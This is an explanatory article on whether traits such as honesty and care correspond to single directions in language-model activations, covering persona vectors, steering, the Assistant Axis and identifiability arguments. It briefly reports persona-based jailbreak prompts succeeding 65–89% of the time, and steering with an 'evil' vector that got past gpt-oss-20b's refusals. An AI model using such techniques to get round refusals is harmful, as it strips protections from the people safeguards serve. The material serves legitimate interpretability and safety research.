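# Are traits such as honesty and care carried by single directions in neural networks?

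## What does it mean to say that a trait is a direction in a neural network?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of arithmetic steps, each of which produces lists of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to work out what those numbers represent. They often report that in language models, the networks behind chatbots, a trait such as honesty, care or malice corresponds to one direction in the space of these numbers. A trait here is a broad disposition that shows in behaviour across many situations. Researchers use the direction to measure how strongly a model is showing the trait, or to make the model show more or less of it. They disagree about whether a single direction can carry a trait, partly because "a trait is a direction" can mean several things.

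### Activations and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second part that works on one token at a time. The layer computes a contribution and adds it to the vector rather than replacing the vector. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, write this as x_{i+1} = x_i + c_i, where x_i is the vector that enters layer i and c_i is the layer's contribution. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token.

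An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. A list of d numbers marks a point in a space of d dimensions. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has d = 4,096 and 32 layers, so each token produces 32 points in a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction is a vector of length 1 in that space. A feature is any property that the network represents, such as "this word is French" or "this reply is a lie". Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain the usual interpretation of a direction geometrically. If a perpendicular is dropped from the activation onto the line along that direction, the point where it lands reflects how salient the corresponding feature is at that moment.

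### A worked example

Suppose a model had only three numbers per activation, and a researcher had recorded two honest replies and two dishonest ones.

| Reply | Activation | Value along the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | (4, 6, 1) | 7.2 |
| Honest | (6, 4, 3) | 6.8 |
| Dishonest | (1, 2, 3) | 2.2 |
| Dishonest | (3, 0, 1) | 1.8 |

The honest replies average (5, 5, 2) and the dishonest ones (2, 1, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the difference in means, (3, 4, 0). Its length is 5, and dividing by 5 gives the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, do the same at full scale, with 100 pairs of short texts such as "a teacher is happy" and "a teacher is sad".

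The researcher measures a new activation along v by taking the dot product, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. For h = (4, 2, 5), this gives 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 + 0 × 5 = 4.0, which is closer to the dishonest average of 2.0 than to the honest average of 7.0.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv. With α = 3, the activation moves to (5.8, 4.4, 5), with the third number unchanged, and its value along v rises to 7.0, the honest average. A given α is hard to interpret without knowing how long the activations are, so *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) expresses α as a fraction of their typical length.

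Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction, giving h − (v·h)v. In this example, it leaves (1.6, −1.2, 5), whose value along v is 0. This value is below even those of the dishonest replies, so ablating a direction is not the same as setting a trait to its average level.

Another way to find a direction is to train a linear probe, a classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of activations. Training picks the weights that best separate the two groups, and these weights define the direction. According to a lemma in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), the difference in means matches the optimal direction of a classic linear classifier when the activations in each group scatter equally in all directions. Otherwise, the two methods can give different directions for the same trait and data.

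### How researchers extract a persona vector

The standard procedure for character traits comes from Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is the difference in means between responses that show a trait and responses that show its opposite. For example, *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) applied a version of this procedure to empathy, which is closely related to care, in a small Llama model.

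To start the procedure, a second language model takes the trait's name and a short description and writes five pairs of opposed system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins). For empathy, one prompt instructs the model to show compassion and listen attentively, while its opposite instructs it to be detached and treat the person's feelings as irrelevant. The second model also writes 40 questions that give the trait a chance to appear, such as how one would support a close friend who has just lost a job. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the template, which forbids questions that ask for the trait outright.

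The model under study then answers every question under every prompt, which gave Karny and colleagues 5 × 2 × 40 = 400 responses. A third model, the judge, scores each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. Researchers keep the responses to positive prompts that score above 50 and the responses to negative prompts that score below 50, because a model does not always follow its system prompt and including its failures would weaken the contrast between the two sets.

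For each remaining response, the researchers then record the activation at every token and take the mean at each layer. They average these means separately over the positive and negative responses, and subtract the negative average from the positive one. This gives one candidate vector per layer, so they have to choose a layer. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) tried steering at a range of layers and kept the one that produced the most trait expression while the text stayed coherent. Lu and colleagues took the middle layer, and *Persona Matters* (2026) uses one layer per model for all traits. The layer where steering works best is not necessarily the best one for reading the trait.

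The subtraction also keeps any average differences between the two sets of responses that are unrelated to the trait. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) replicates the procedure for 240 traits and records activations while the model processes the system prompt together with the reply. A trait's vector may therefore include some of the difference between being told to be kind and being told to be cold, along with any differences in tone or length. Responses generated without the system prompt would give a cleaner vector, but most models will not show an unwelcome trait unless instructed to.

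Some models do not show a trait even when prompted to. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, could not extract an "evil" vector from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in the normal way, because the model refused to produce any positive examples. The replication in *Anatomy of Post-Training* had a milder version of this problem. So few "evil" responses passed the judge's filter that the pipeline used the unfiltered set, which happened for no other trait. Models partway through their initial training do not yet follow system prompts, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues instead gave them third-person descriptions of a character called Alex and asked how Alex would act. A persona vector thus depends on a written description of the trait, a judge's interpretation of that description, and a model that can respond both with and without the trait.

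### The linear representation hypothesis

The procedure returns a direction whenever the two averages differ, whatever the model is doing inside. Treating that direction as the trait's representation requires a further assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, which is that networks represent features as directions in activation space. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguished a weak form of the hypothesis, that some or many features are directions, from a strong form, that all or the vast majority are. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative, since finding many features that are directions is poor evidence about the features nobody has checked.

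In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collected counterexamples to the strong form, including days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. They argue that the weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because it claims only that some features are directions, and finding a feature that isn't one doesn't contradict that. The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" appeared in 11 new papers in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and many of these papers use the hypothesis only to justify a linear method.

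Lee and colleagues propose that any claim of linearity should name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. They review earlier results that show why these details matter. In a network trained on the board game Othello, probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%, so a small change in the definition of the feature decided whether it looked linear. The data can matter as much. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman" on one test and under 30% on a larger one. Under the proposal, "honesty is a direction" would have to become a claim such as "in Llama 3.1 8B, after layer 16, a weighted sum of the activation identifies lies with less than 5% error over a stated set of questions."

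The proposal also requires a researcher to say whether a claim is about formation or use. A claim about formation concerns how the network turns an input into activations. It holds if a weighted sum of the activations, plus a constant, recovers the feature with an average error below some tolerance. A claim about use concerns how the activations affect the output. It holds if changing the representation changes the model's behaviour to match. Probes support only claims about formation, because a network can hold information that its later layers do not use.

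A feature can be a direction in two senses, which Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call linear representation and linear accessibility. A feature is linearly represented if the network encodes it by adding a vector to the activation, and linearly accessible if an observer can recover it with a weighted sum of the activation's values. Linear representation does not guarantee linear accessibility, because when a network stores more features than it has dimensions, their directions overlap, and a weighted sum meant for one feature also picks up traces of others.

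### Four claims about a trait

Saying that honesty or care is a direction in a neural network can mean at least four things. One is that the trait can be read along a direction, because activations from honest and dishonest replies have different values along it. Another is that the trait can be steered along a direction, so that pushing activations one way makes replies more honest. A stronger claim is that no other direction can be used to read or steer the trait. The strongest is that the model's own computation depends on this direction, so that when the model is honest without any interference, it is honest because of its activation's value along that direction.

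The three-number example shows how these differ. Reading along v separates the honest replies from the dishonest ones without error. The first number alone also does this (4 and 6 against 1 and 3), as does the second (6 and 4 against 2 and 0), even though those two directions are at right angles to each other. Suppose now that only the second number affects whether the later layers produce a lie. Steering along the first number then has no effect on lying, even though that number separates the replies perfectly. Steering along v works because each unit of it adds 0.8 to the second number. Steering along (0, 0.8, 0.6) works equally well, though it points in a different direction. So v is readable and steerable, but it is not unique, and only its second component affects whether the model lies.

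In a real network, nobody knows that route beforehand, and successful steering does not reveal it. Strong steering can push an activation to a value that the model never reaches by itself, and the resulting behavior may have little to do with how the model normally comes to be honest. The survey's definition of use does not specify the type of intervention, so adding a vector qualifies, as does replacing part of an activation with the corresponding part from another input. Replacement usually stays closer to values that occur naturally, so it gives better evidence of how the model ordinarily works. The claims would therefore need different tests.

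### Concept, expression and disposition

The word "trait" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to a concept, its expression or a disposition. A model has to represent the concept of dishonesty to summarise a novel about a swindler, even if the summary is entirely truthful. It expresses dishonesty when it misleads a user in a particular reply. Its disposition is a pattern across many situations, which covers whether it tends to mislead, with which users, on which topics and when there is something to gain.

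One direction can respond to more than one thing, such as a concept in the model's input and the model's coming behaviour, and researchers do not always know which. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) takes a high value along a steering vector as a sign that the model recognises the vector's concept in its input. Karny and colleagues read the value at the last token of the system prompt and treat it as a forecast of how the chatbot will behave. A system prompt that warned at length against cruelty might produce a high value along a direction for the concept of cruelty, but it should not produce one along a direction that predicts cruel behaviour.

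Unlike the other two, the disposition resides in the weights, the numbers that training fixes. Activations exist only while a model is processing text, so whatever keeps a model honest from one conversation to the next has to be in the weights. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the weights hold a large repertoire of possible behaviour, some of it contradictory, and that the position along a persona vector selects which part is active. A persona vector would then select behaviour rather than store character, and the disposition would include whatever in the weights determines that position in each new situation. They also describe a case in which direction and disposition are nearly the same. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, can amount to adding one fixed vector to the residual stream every time the model runs. If that vector points along a persona vector,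 the training has the same effect as permanent steering.

Existing measurements mostly concern expression. Moskvoretskii and colleagues define a persona as a behavioural disposition, but they score individual responses, ten to each of 20 neutral prompts. These scores are a reasonable practical stand-in for a disposition, but the prompts are a thin sample of "many situations". This matters in practice, because in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors*, vectors extracted from prompts designed to bring out a style lost much of their effect when the task changed to summarising or writing emails.

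### How to read a cosine similarity

Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite. In the worked example, v has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the first axis and 0.8 with the second. Whether 0.6 is high depends on the number of dimensions.

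*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives the typical size of the cosine between two random directions in d dimensions. If we rotate the axes so that the first direction lies along axis one, the cosine is the first number of the second direction. The second direction has length 1, so the squares of its d numbers add up to 1. No axis is special, so each square averages 1/d, and the typical size of the cosine is 1/√d. In three dimensions this is 0.58, so a cosine of 0.6 is unremarkable. In 4,096 dimensions it is 0.016, so 0.6 would be nearly 40 times the typical chance value.

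A cosine near zero between two traits' directions is weak evidence that the traits are independent, because almost any two unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are close to perpendicular. Lee and colleagues describe how this weakened an earlier finding that concepts which can vary separately have perpendicular directions, because random concepts also had nearly perpendicular directions.

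A high cosine may also mean less than the 1/√d rule suggests, because the rule assumes that vectors point in every direction equally often, and those in a real network don't. In two of the three models that Lu and colleagues studied, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation among 240 trait vectors. Vectors that vary mostly within a few dimensions tend to have cosines further from zero than the rule predicts. Patrawala and colleagues measured this effect for the contributions of neighbouring layers in Llama 3.1 8B. A cosine of −0.1 would be six standard deviations from zero if the vectors were spread evenly, but when vectors are drawn from the layers' real outputs, a typical case at or below −0.1 is only about three standard deviations out.

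A better baseline uses random directions that resemble the real ones. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares a steering vector with three sets of random vectors. The first set is spread evenly over the whole space. The second stays within the eight dimensions along which activations vary most, where the typical chance cosine is 1/√8, or 0.35. A cosine of 0.3 between two trait vectors is therefore ordinary by the second baseline, though it would be far above chance by the first. The third set is built from the original pairs of examples, but which member of each pair counts as positive is chosen at random. These shuffled vectors keep most of the data's peculiarities, though they can still partly align with the real vector.

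Cosine similarity also does not reliably predict a vector's effect on behaviour. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that persona vectors from very early in a model's training could steer the finished model, although the earliest had a cosine of only about 0.3 with their final versions. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) studied vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning more faithful. In one Qwen model, vectors extracted with different prompt cues had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 with one another, but steering with them had no effect on behaviour.

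## What is the evidence that single directions carry traits?

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in a paper on three traits: evil, sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right) and hallucination (making up facts). Adding a trait's vector to the model's activations as it wrote made its replies show more of that trait. The researchers could also use the vectors to predict how fine-tuning would change a model's character, because training that made a model more evil moved its activations along the evil vector. Beckmann and Butlin draw on this work to explain why training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour broadly.

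Zeng and colleagues have since repeated the steering for all three traits on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the models in the original study. Two judge models scored the replies, and their curves of trait expression against steering strength were similar. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on replies written in an evil character, and the models then showed the trait in domains the training had not covered. They link this change to internal representations of character that also seem to be involved when particular prompts bring out the trait, though such representations need not be a single direction.

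Chen and colleagues' finding about fine-tuning is stronger evidence than their other finding because they didn't manipulate the activations directly. Training changed the weights, the trait appeared, and the activations shifted along a direction they had found through prompting. But this is still a correlation, since training on malicious replies shifts activations along many directions at once, and several of them might track the trait equally well.

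### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues studied whole characters rather than single traits. They had three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, such as editor, consultant, ghost and hive. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five system prompts, which gave 1,200 replies. They then averaged the activations over the replies that fitted the role to get its vector.

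They then ran principal component analysis on the role vectors. This method finds the direction, or component, along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Depending on the model, it took 4 to 19 components to account for 70% of the variation among roles. The first component ran from fantastical characters such as bards and leviathans to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. Roles fell in nearly the same order along it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Later components were less similar across models, and Gemma's third had almost nothing in common with the third component in the other two.

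The models' default character, the helpful assistant, lay 3% of the range from one end of the first component. It was somewhere in the middle on the other leading components. An analysis of 240 traits gave a similar first component, with "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" at one end and "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter" at the other. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average activation over roles the model fully played.

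Steering away from the Assistant end made models more likely to drop their identity. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the company that built it, but under steering it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering pushed Llama and Gemma into mystical, poetic prose. Steering towards the Assistant end made models harder to manipulate. Lu and colleagues tested this with 1,100 prompts that ask a model to adopt a persona willing to help with something harmful. Without steering, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, while the same questions with no persona got harmful replies less than 5% of the time. Steering towards the Assistant reduced the success rate significantly, mostly because the models redirected the answer to something harmless rather than refusing.

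A gentler intervention, activation capping, changes an activation only when its value along the axis falls below a floor τ:

h ← h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

If the floor is 5 and the value is 2, capping adds 3v; if the value is 6, it adds nothing. With the floor at the 25th percentile of values recorded across the assistant and the roles, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% with no loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The model often reaches this floor unaided, so the result is better evidence about how it ordinarily works than adding a large multiple of v would be. However, capping had a useful effect only when applied to several layers at once, with the best settings using 8 layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama, so the intervention was not limited to one direction at one layer.

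The axis measures how much a model resembles its default assistant, not how good its character is. In one test, Qwen played a role and then received an unrelated harmful request. Its position on the axis during the first reply correlated with compliance with the harmful request in the second at 0.39 to 0.52, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. Angel and demon roles were about equally far from the default assistant, but Qwen complied more often in the demon roles.

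### Persona vectors during pretraining

Models learn to predict text during pretraining, before they are trained to act as assistants. Lu and colleagues found signs that the axis exists before assistant training. When they steered two models that had only been pretrained towards the Assistant end, completions of "My job is to" described therapists and consultants more often and religious callings less often.

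To find out when such directions form, Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 saved stages of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. They found usable vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining. The directions may form even earlier, since the method needs a model that can already write coherent text. Evil reached its full steering effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end. The researchers attribute this difference to how common and how simple each trait is in the training text, though they did not measure either.

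These early vectors could still steer the finished chat model, even though three further rounds of training had made it less prone to evil and sycophancy. Most of that reduction came from one round, which trained the model on pairs of better and worse replies. Later training therefore seems to weaken a trait without removing its direction. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave similar results except for evil. Its evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the chat version.

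A direction that reflects a trait, rather than one way of writing about it, should work across kinds of text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted separate evil vectors from character descriptions, dialogue and narration, and tested each on all three. The table shows the average rise in the evil score, which runs from 0 to 100 and started below 2.

| Source of the vector | Tested on description | Tested on dialogue | Tested on narration |
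|---|---|---|---|
| Description | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogue | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Narration | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |

Every rise except the one from dialogue to narration was statistically significant. The columns differ more than the rows, so the format of the test mattered more than the source of the vector. Scores started close to zero and the standard deviations ran from 18 to 35 points, so some answers became very evil while many hardly changed.

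### An audit of 53 traits

Three or four traits are a narrow basis for a claim about traits in general. Zeng and colleagues extracted vectors for 53 traits, covering clinicians' conduct, general personality and style, the teaching of young children, and work as an autonomous agent. They steered Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b at increasing strengths and sorted the traits into three groups. A trait was natural if it scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and the strongest steering added no more than 10 points. A trait that started below 70 was steerable if it rose by at least 10 points and intractable if it did not. Traits for which the usual procedure gave no usable vector also counted as intractable.

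| Domain (number of traits) | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, plus evil |
| Teaching (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agent (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

Steering therefore worked as hoped for 28 of the 53 traits in one model and 18 in the other. The largest gains came from exaggerated or unwelcome styles such as hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy. The evidence for steering is weakest for the traits closest to honesty and care. Both models already showed empathy, trustworthiness, patience, gentleness and ethical conduct without steering, so there was little room to increase them. Subtracting the vector to see whether these traits decline would be a better test, but the audit did not do this systematically.

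The traits that resisted were mostly clinical failings and general traits close to harm, but resistance did not always mean that no direction existed. gpt-oss-20b refused to play an evil character, so Zeng and colleagues extracted an evil vector from a publicly available version fine-tuned to be less scrupulous. Adding that vector to the original model raised its evil score to an average of 62 at the best layer and strength. Some refusals remained, in which the model wrote in its reasoning that it was heading towards harmful content and then changed course.

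Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen3-8B with two vectors at a time, for all 171 pairs of the general traits. If each trait had its own direction that worked independently, both traits should have appeared. Both appeared in 64 pairs. In 67 pairs one trait dominated, and in 40 both fell more than 20 points below the level each reached alone. Both vectors were applied at full strength, so some of these failures may have come from steering too strongly overall rather than from a conflict between the traits.

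The audit also lacked a control using random vectors of the same length, so it is hard to tell how much of a change comes from the trait's direction and how much from disturbing the model at all. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did run random and shuffled controls.

### Why training favours directions at the last layer

There are also theoretical reasons to expect directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from the last step of a language model. The model has a vector γ(y) for every possible next token y and computes a final activation λ(x) for the text so far, x. The softmax function then makes the probability of y proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" and taking the logarithm gives

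ln [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

The log-odds are therefore a dot product with a fixed vector. If the difference between "woman" and "man" points the same way as the difference between "queen" and "king", and likewise for other pairs, one direction is enough to read gender from the final activation. Park and colleagues also prove that steering along a second direction, when one exists, raises the odds of the female word without changing the odds for concepts that can vary separately, such as whether the text is in English or French.

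These theorems take the parallel differences as given. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, explain why training might produce them. Suppose some texts make it certain that the next word is female and others that it is male. After the first kind, the model should give "king" zero probability. Cross-entropy, the standard measure of error in training, penalises any probability left on the wrong word, but the model computes probabilities with exponentials, which never reach zero. Training therefore keeps pushing the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" to separate the two kinds of text more sharply. Many directions would separate them, but gradient descent, the step-by-step method that adjusts the weights, tends towards the one with the widest margin. Training on the same two kinds of text also shapes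 the difference between "woman" and "man", so that difference tends towards the same direction.

The proof holds the activations for the texts fixed and covers only part of the training problem. Jiang and colleagues also assume that each token reveals the value of every concept. But they found parallel differences in simulations, and some of the theory's predictions held in LLaMA-2.

Even at the last layer, a trait is harder to fit into this account than gender. A single word can show gender, but no pair of tokens differs only in honesty, because "yes" can be true in answer to one question and a lie in answer to another. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a theory for traits themselves and concludes that the changes a persona makes to activations are approximately linear. But its proof assumes that adding one vector brings a trait's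 score close to the maximum, so it doesn't explain why steering works.

### The gap between the last layer and the middle

Lee and colleagues point out that the theorems of Park and of Jiang apply only to the activation just before the model converts it into probabilities. An activation at layer 16 of 32 passes through 16 more layers, each of which does more than take weighted sums. The log-odds of the next token are therefore not a dot product between that activation and a fixed vector, so the theorems' argument does not apply to it.

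Researchers usually read and steer traits in these middle layers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used layers 16 and 20, and the best layer in the audit was most often 20 for Qwen3-8B and 15 for gpt-oss-20b. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier study of properties including truthfulness, sycophancy and hallucination, in which probing and steering both worked best at layer 15 of 28. They also note that the known non-linear representations appeared most often at the last layer, where the theory gives the least reason to expect them, and nobody has yet explained why.

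One proposal is that networks store information linearly because this makes it easy to retrieve. A layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input, so it can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step. Lee and colleagues consider this explanation largely speculative. Another possible cause is the training data. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) tested whether a linear function could turn a model's representation of one term in a factual relation, such as a country, into its representation of the other, such as the country's capital. At every stage of pretraining, this worked better for relations whose two terms often occur together in the training text. It worked for countries and capitals but not for companies and their chief executives. The finding extends to the middle layers, but it is a correlation and concerns facts rather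 than traits. If evil is more common than humour in training text, the finding would fit with evil forming a direction first.

### How many features can linear storage hold?

A model needs far more features than it has dimensions, and linear storage can hold them if only a few are active at once. Garg and colleagues calculated that about k² log m dimensions are enough to store m features and read each one back with a weighted sum, when at most k features are active at once. Their lower bound is nearly as high. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

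The main obstacle is interference between features whose directions overlap. If k features are active and no overlap exceeds μ, the total error stays below kμ, so keeping the error under ε requires overlaps no larger than ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d, so d must grow with k², and keeping all pairs of m directions apart adds the factor log m. By the formula in the proof, about 3,600 dimensions are enough for a million features with values between −1 and 1, if four are active at once and an error of 0.5 is acceptable. With eight active, the formula gives about 14,500. If a weighted sum doesn't have to recover the features, the number of dimensions needed grows only in proportion to k.

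The result shows that a network could give every trait its own direction, but not that any network does. It also complicates the idea of a single direction, because the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the one the network uses to write it. Suppose a network writes "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1). A text with both features has the activation (2, 1). The dot product with (1, −1) recovers "cat" exactly, because (1, −1) is perpendicular to the vector for "happy", but the network wrote "cat" as (1, 0). Garg and colleagues prove that in more dimensions the reading and writing directions for a feature can be almost perpendicular, unless the vectors' lengths are restricted. A probe and a steering vector for the same trait may therefore point in different directions even if both are correct.

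### Which claims does the evidence support?

The evidence supports the first two of the four claims in the previous section, that researchers can read and steer some traits along a direction. The shifts after fine-tuning support the claim about reading, as does, more weakly, the link between the Assistant Axis and harmful replies. The evidence for steering is broader, but it is strongest for vices and styles. Capping provides a little evidence about the fourth claim, that the model's own computation depends on the direction, because it keeps activations within their usual range.

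None of these studies was designed to test whether a trait has only one direction, but some of their results suggest that it doesn't. Evil vectors from three kinds of text all worked, as did vectors from early in pretraining that pointed well away from the final ones. Lu and colleagues found that the first principal component worked as well as the Assistant Axis for their interventions, although their cosine similarity was sometimes as low as 0.71 at the middle layer.

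## Why can many different directions steer the same behaviour?

Steering changes behaviour only through the parts of a vector that later layers respond to, so two very different vectors can have the same effect. Suppose an activation had three numbers, and the later layers responded only to its dot product with w = (1, 0.5, 0). All four vectors in this table raise the dot product by 1:

| Steering vector | Dot product with w | Length |
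|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 2, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 5) | 1 | 5.10 |
| (0.8, 0.4, 0) | 1 | 0.89 |

The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) are orthogonal, but no test of the model's behaviour could distinguish them. The vector (1, 0, 5) also has the same effect, although most of its length comes from its third number, which contributes nothing. Of all the vectors with this effect, only (0.8, 0.4, 0) points along w. It is also the shortest, because every other one has some of its length in directions that don't affect the later layers.

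The null space is the set of changes that leave the output the same. In this example, it is the plane perpendicular to w, which contains (0, 0, 1) and (−1, 2, 0). Adding any vector in that plane to a steering vector gives another with the same effect. For instance, adding (−1, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 0) gives (0, 2, 0).

### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, apply this reasoning to whole language models. A model's last step produces logits, the scores that it converts into probabilities for the next token. The Jacobian J is a table of how much each logit changes when each number in an activation changes slightly. Steering with αv therefore changes the logits by about αJv. If some other vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

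J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v + v₀ has the same effect as v, to first order. The rank r of the Jacobian is the number of independent directions to which the logits respond. The null space has d − r dimensions, so it contains infinitely many choices of v₀ whenever r is less than d.

Their main proposition is that steering vectors are not identifiable. A researcher with access to one layer cannot use the model's outputs to distinguish any steering vector from infinitely many others that point in different directions. The proposition assumes that the layers are smooth enough to have a Jacobian, that steering has some effect, and that there are no further constraints on the vector. A constraint such as requiring most of the vector's numbers to be zero could single one out.

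The proof establishes less than the proposition states. Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent if they give the same outputs for every prompt and at every steering strength. But a Jacobian describes the effect of small changes to one activation, so it differs from prompt to prompt and becomes less accurate as steering gets stronger. A vector that has no effect on one prompt could have a large effect on another. The proposition requires vectors that lie in the Jacobian's null space for every prompt.

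Venkatesh and Kurapath also give an argument from relabelling. If we multiply every activation at a layer by an invertible matrix A and adjust the next layer's weights to undo this, the network computes the same outputs. Steering the new network with Av then has the same effect as steering the original with v. This is correct, but it compares two networks with different weights, so, as they acknowledge, it does not provide a second steering vector for a model whose weights are fixed.

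### How large is the null space?

If the null space shared by all prompts is large, the argument applies to almost any steering vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that the output responds to about 60 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and to 116 to 139 of the 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. They put the null space at 94% of Llama's activation space and at least 86% of Qwen's, though their formula, (d − r)/d, gives about 98% and 93%.

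These numbers, however, come from how activations vary over 200 prompts, not from the Jacobian. If each prompt contributes one activation, 200 prompts can cover at most 200 dimensions, so at least 95% of Llama's space would look empty regardless of what the model did. Pushing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary may also have a large effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath note that they did not check whether the space estimated from activations coincides with the one defined by the Jacobian.

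In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) study the Jacobian from a middle layer to the last one, averaged over many contexts. They prove that the directions with the largest average effect can account for arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variation in activations. They also compared individual Jacobians in four open models, using prompts that ranged from news to Python code. The average Jacobian did not resemble the individual ones, which suggests that which directions matter depends partly on the context.

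As a rough calculation, suppose the logits respond to 57 dimensions of Llama's 4,096-dimensional activation space on any one prompt. If these are always the same 57, as Venkatesh and Kurapath assume, the other 4,039 dimensions stay in the null space however many prompts a researcher tries. If the logits respond to 57 new dimensions on each prompt, 72 prompts cover the whole space and leave no shared null space. Real models presumably fall somewhere in between.

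Other measurements suggest that many directions have a weak effect rather than none. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) averaged the Jacobian of Gemma-2-2B over 1,000 prompts and found that a small number of directions carried most of the influence on the last layer. They call the weakest 768 of its 2,304 directions "quiet", but warn that these do not necessarily form an exact null space. Averaging can also make a direction look quieter than it is. If pushing along a direction raises a logit in half of all contexts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, the average effect is zero.

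*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the effective dimension of a model's computation falls steadily with depth. It measures this dimension by the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared strengths of all directions divided by the square of the largest strength. The stable rank can be low even when every direction affects the output. If one direction in a space of 4,096 had strength 10 and all the others had strength 1, the stable rank would be only about 42, though the null space would be empty.

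The residual stream also makes a huge exact null space unlikely. Each layer adds to the running total, so a vector inserted halfway through the model stays in the total unless later layers cancel it. The argument therefore works better if it claims only that a steering vector can contain a large component with little effect on the output. Experiments are needed to measure how large this component can be before it changes the model's behaviour.

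### Do altered vectors steer equally well?

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness) in the same two models. For each trait they computed a difference in means v, picked a random vector v⊥ orthogonal to it, and compared replies steered with v to replies steered with v + v⊥. They report the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. It averaged 0.119 in one model and 0.131 in the other, and by convention anything below 0.2 is negligible.

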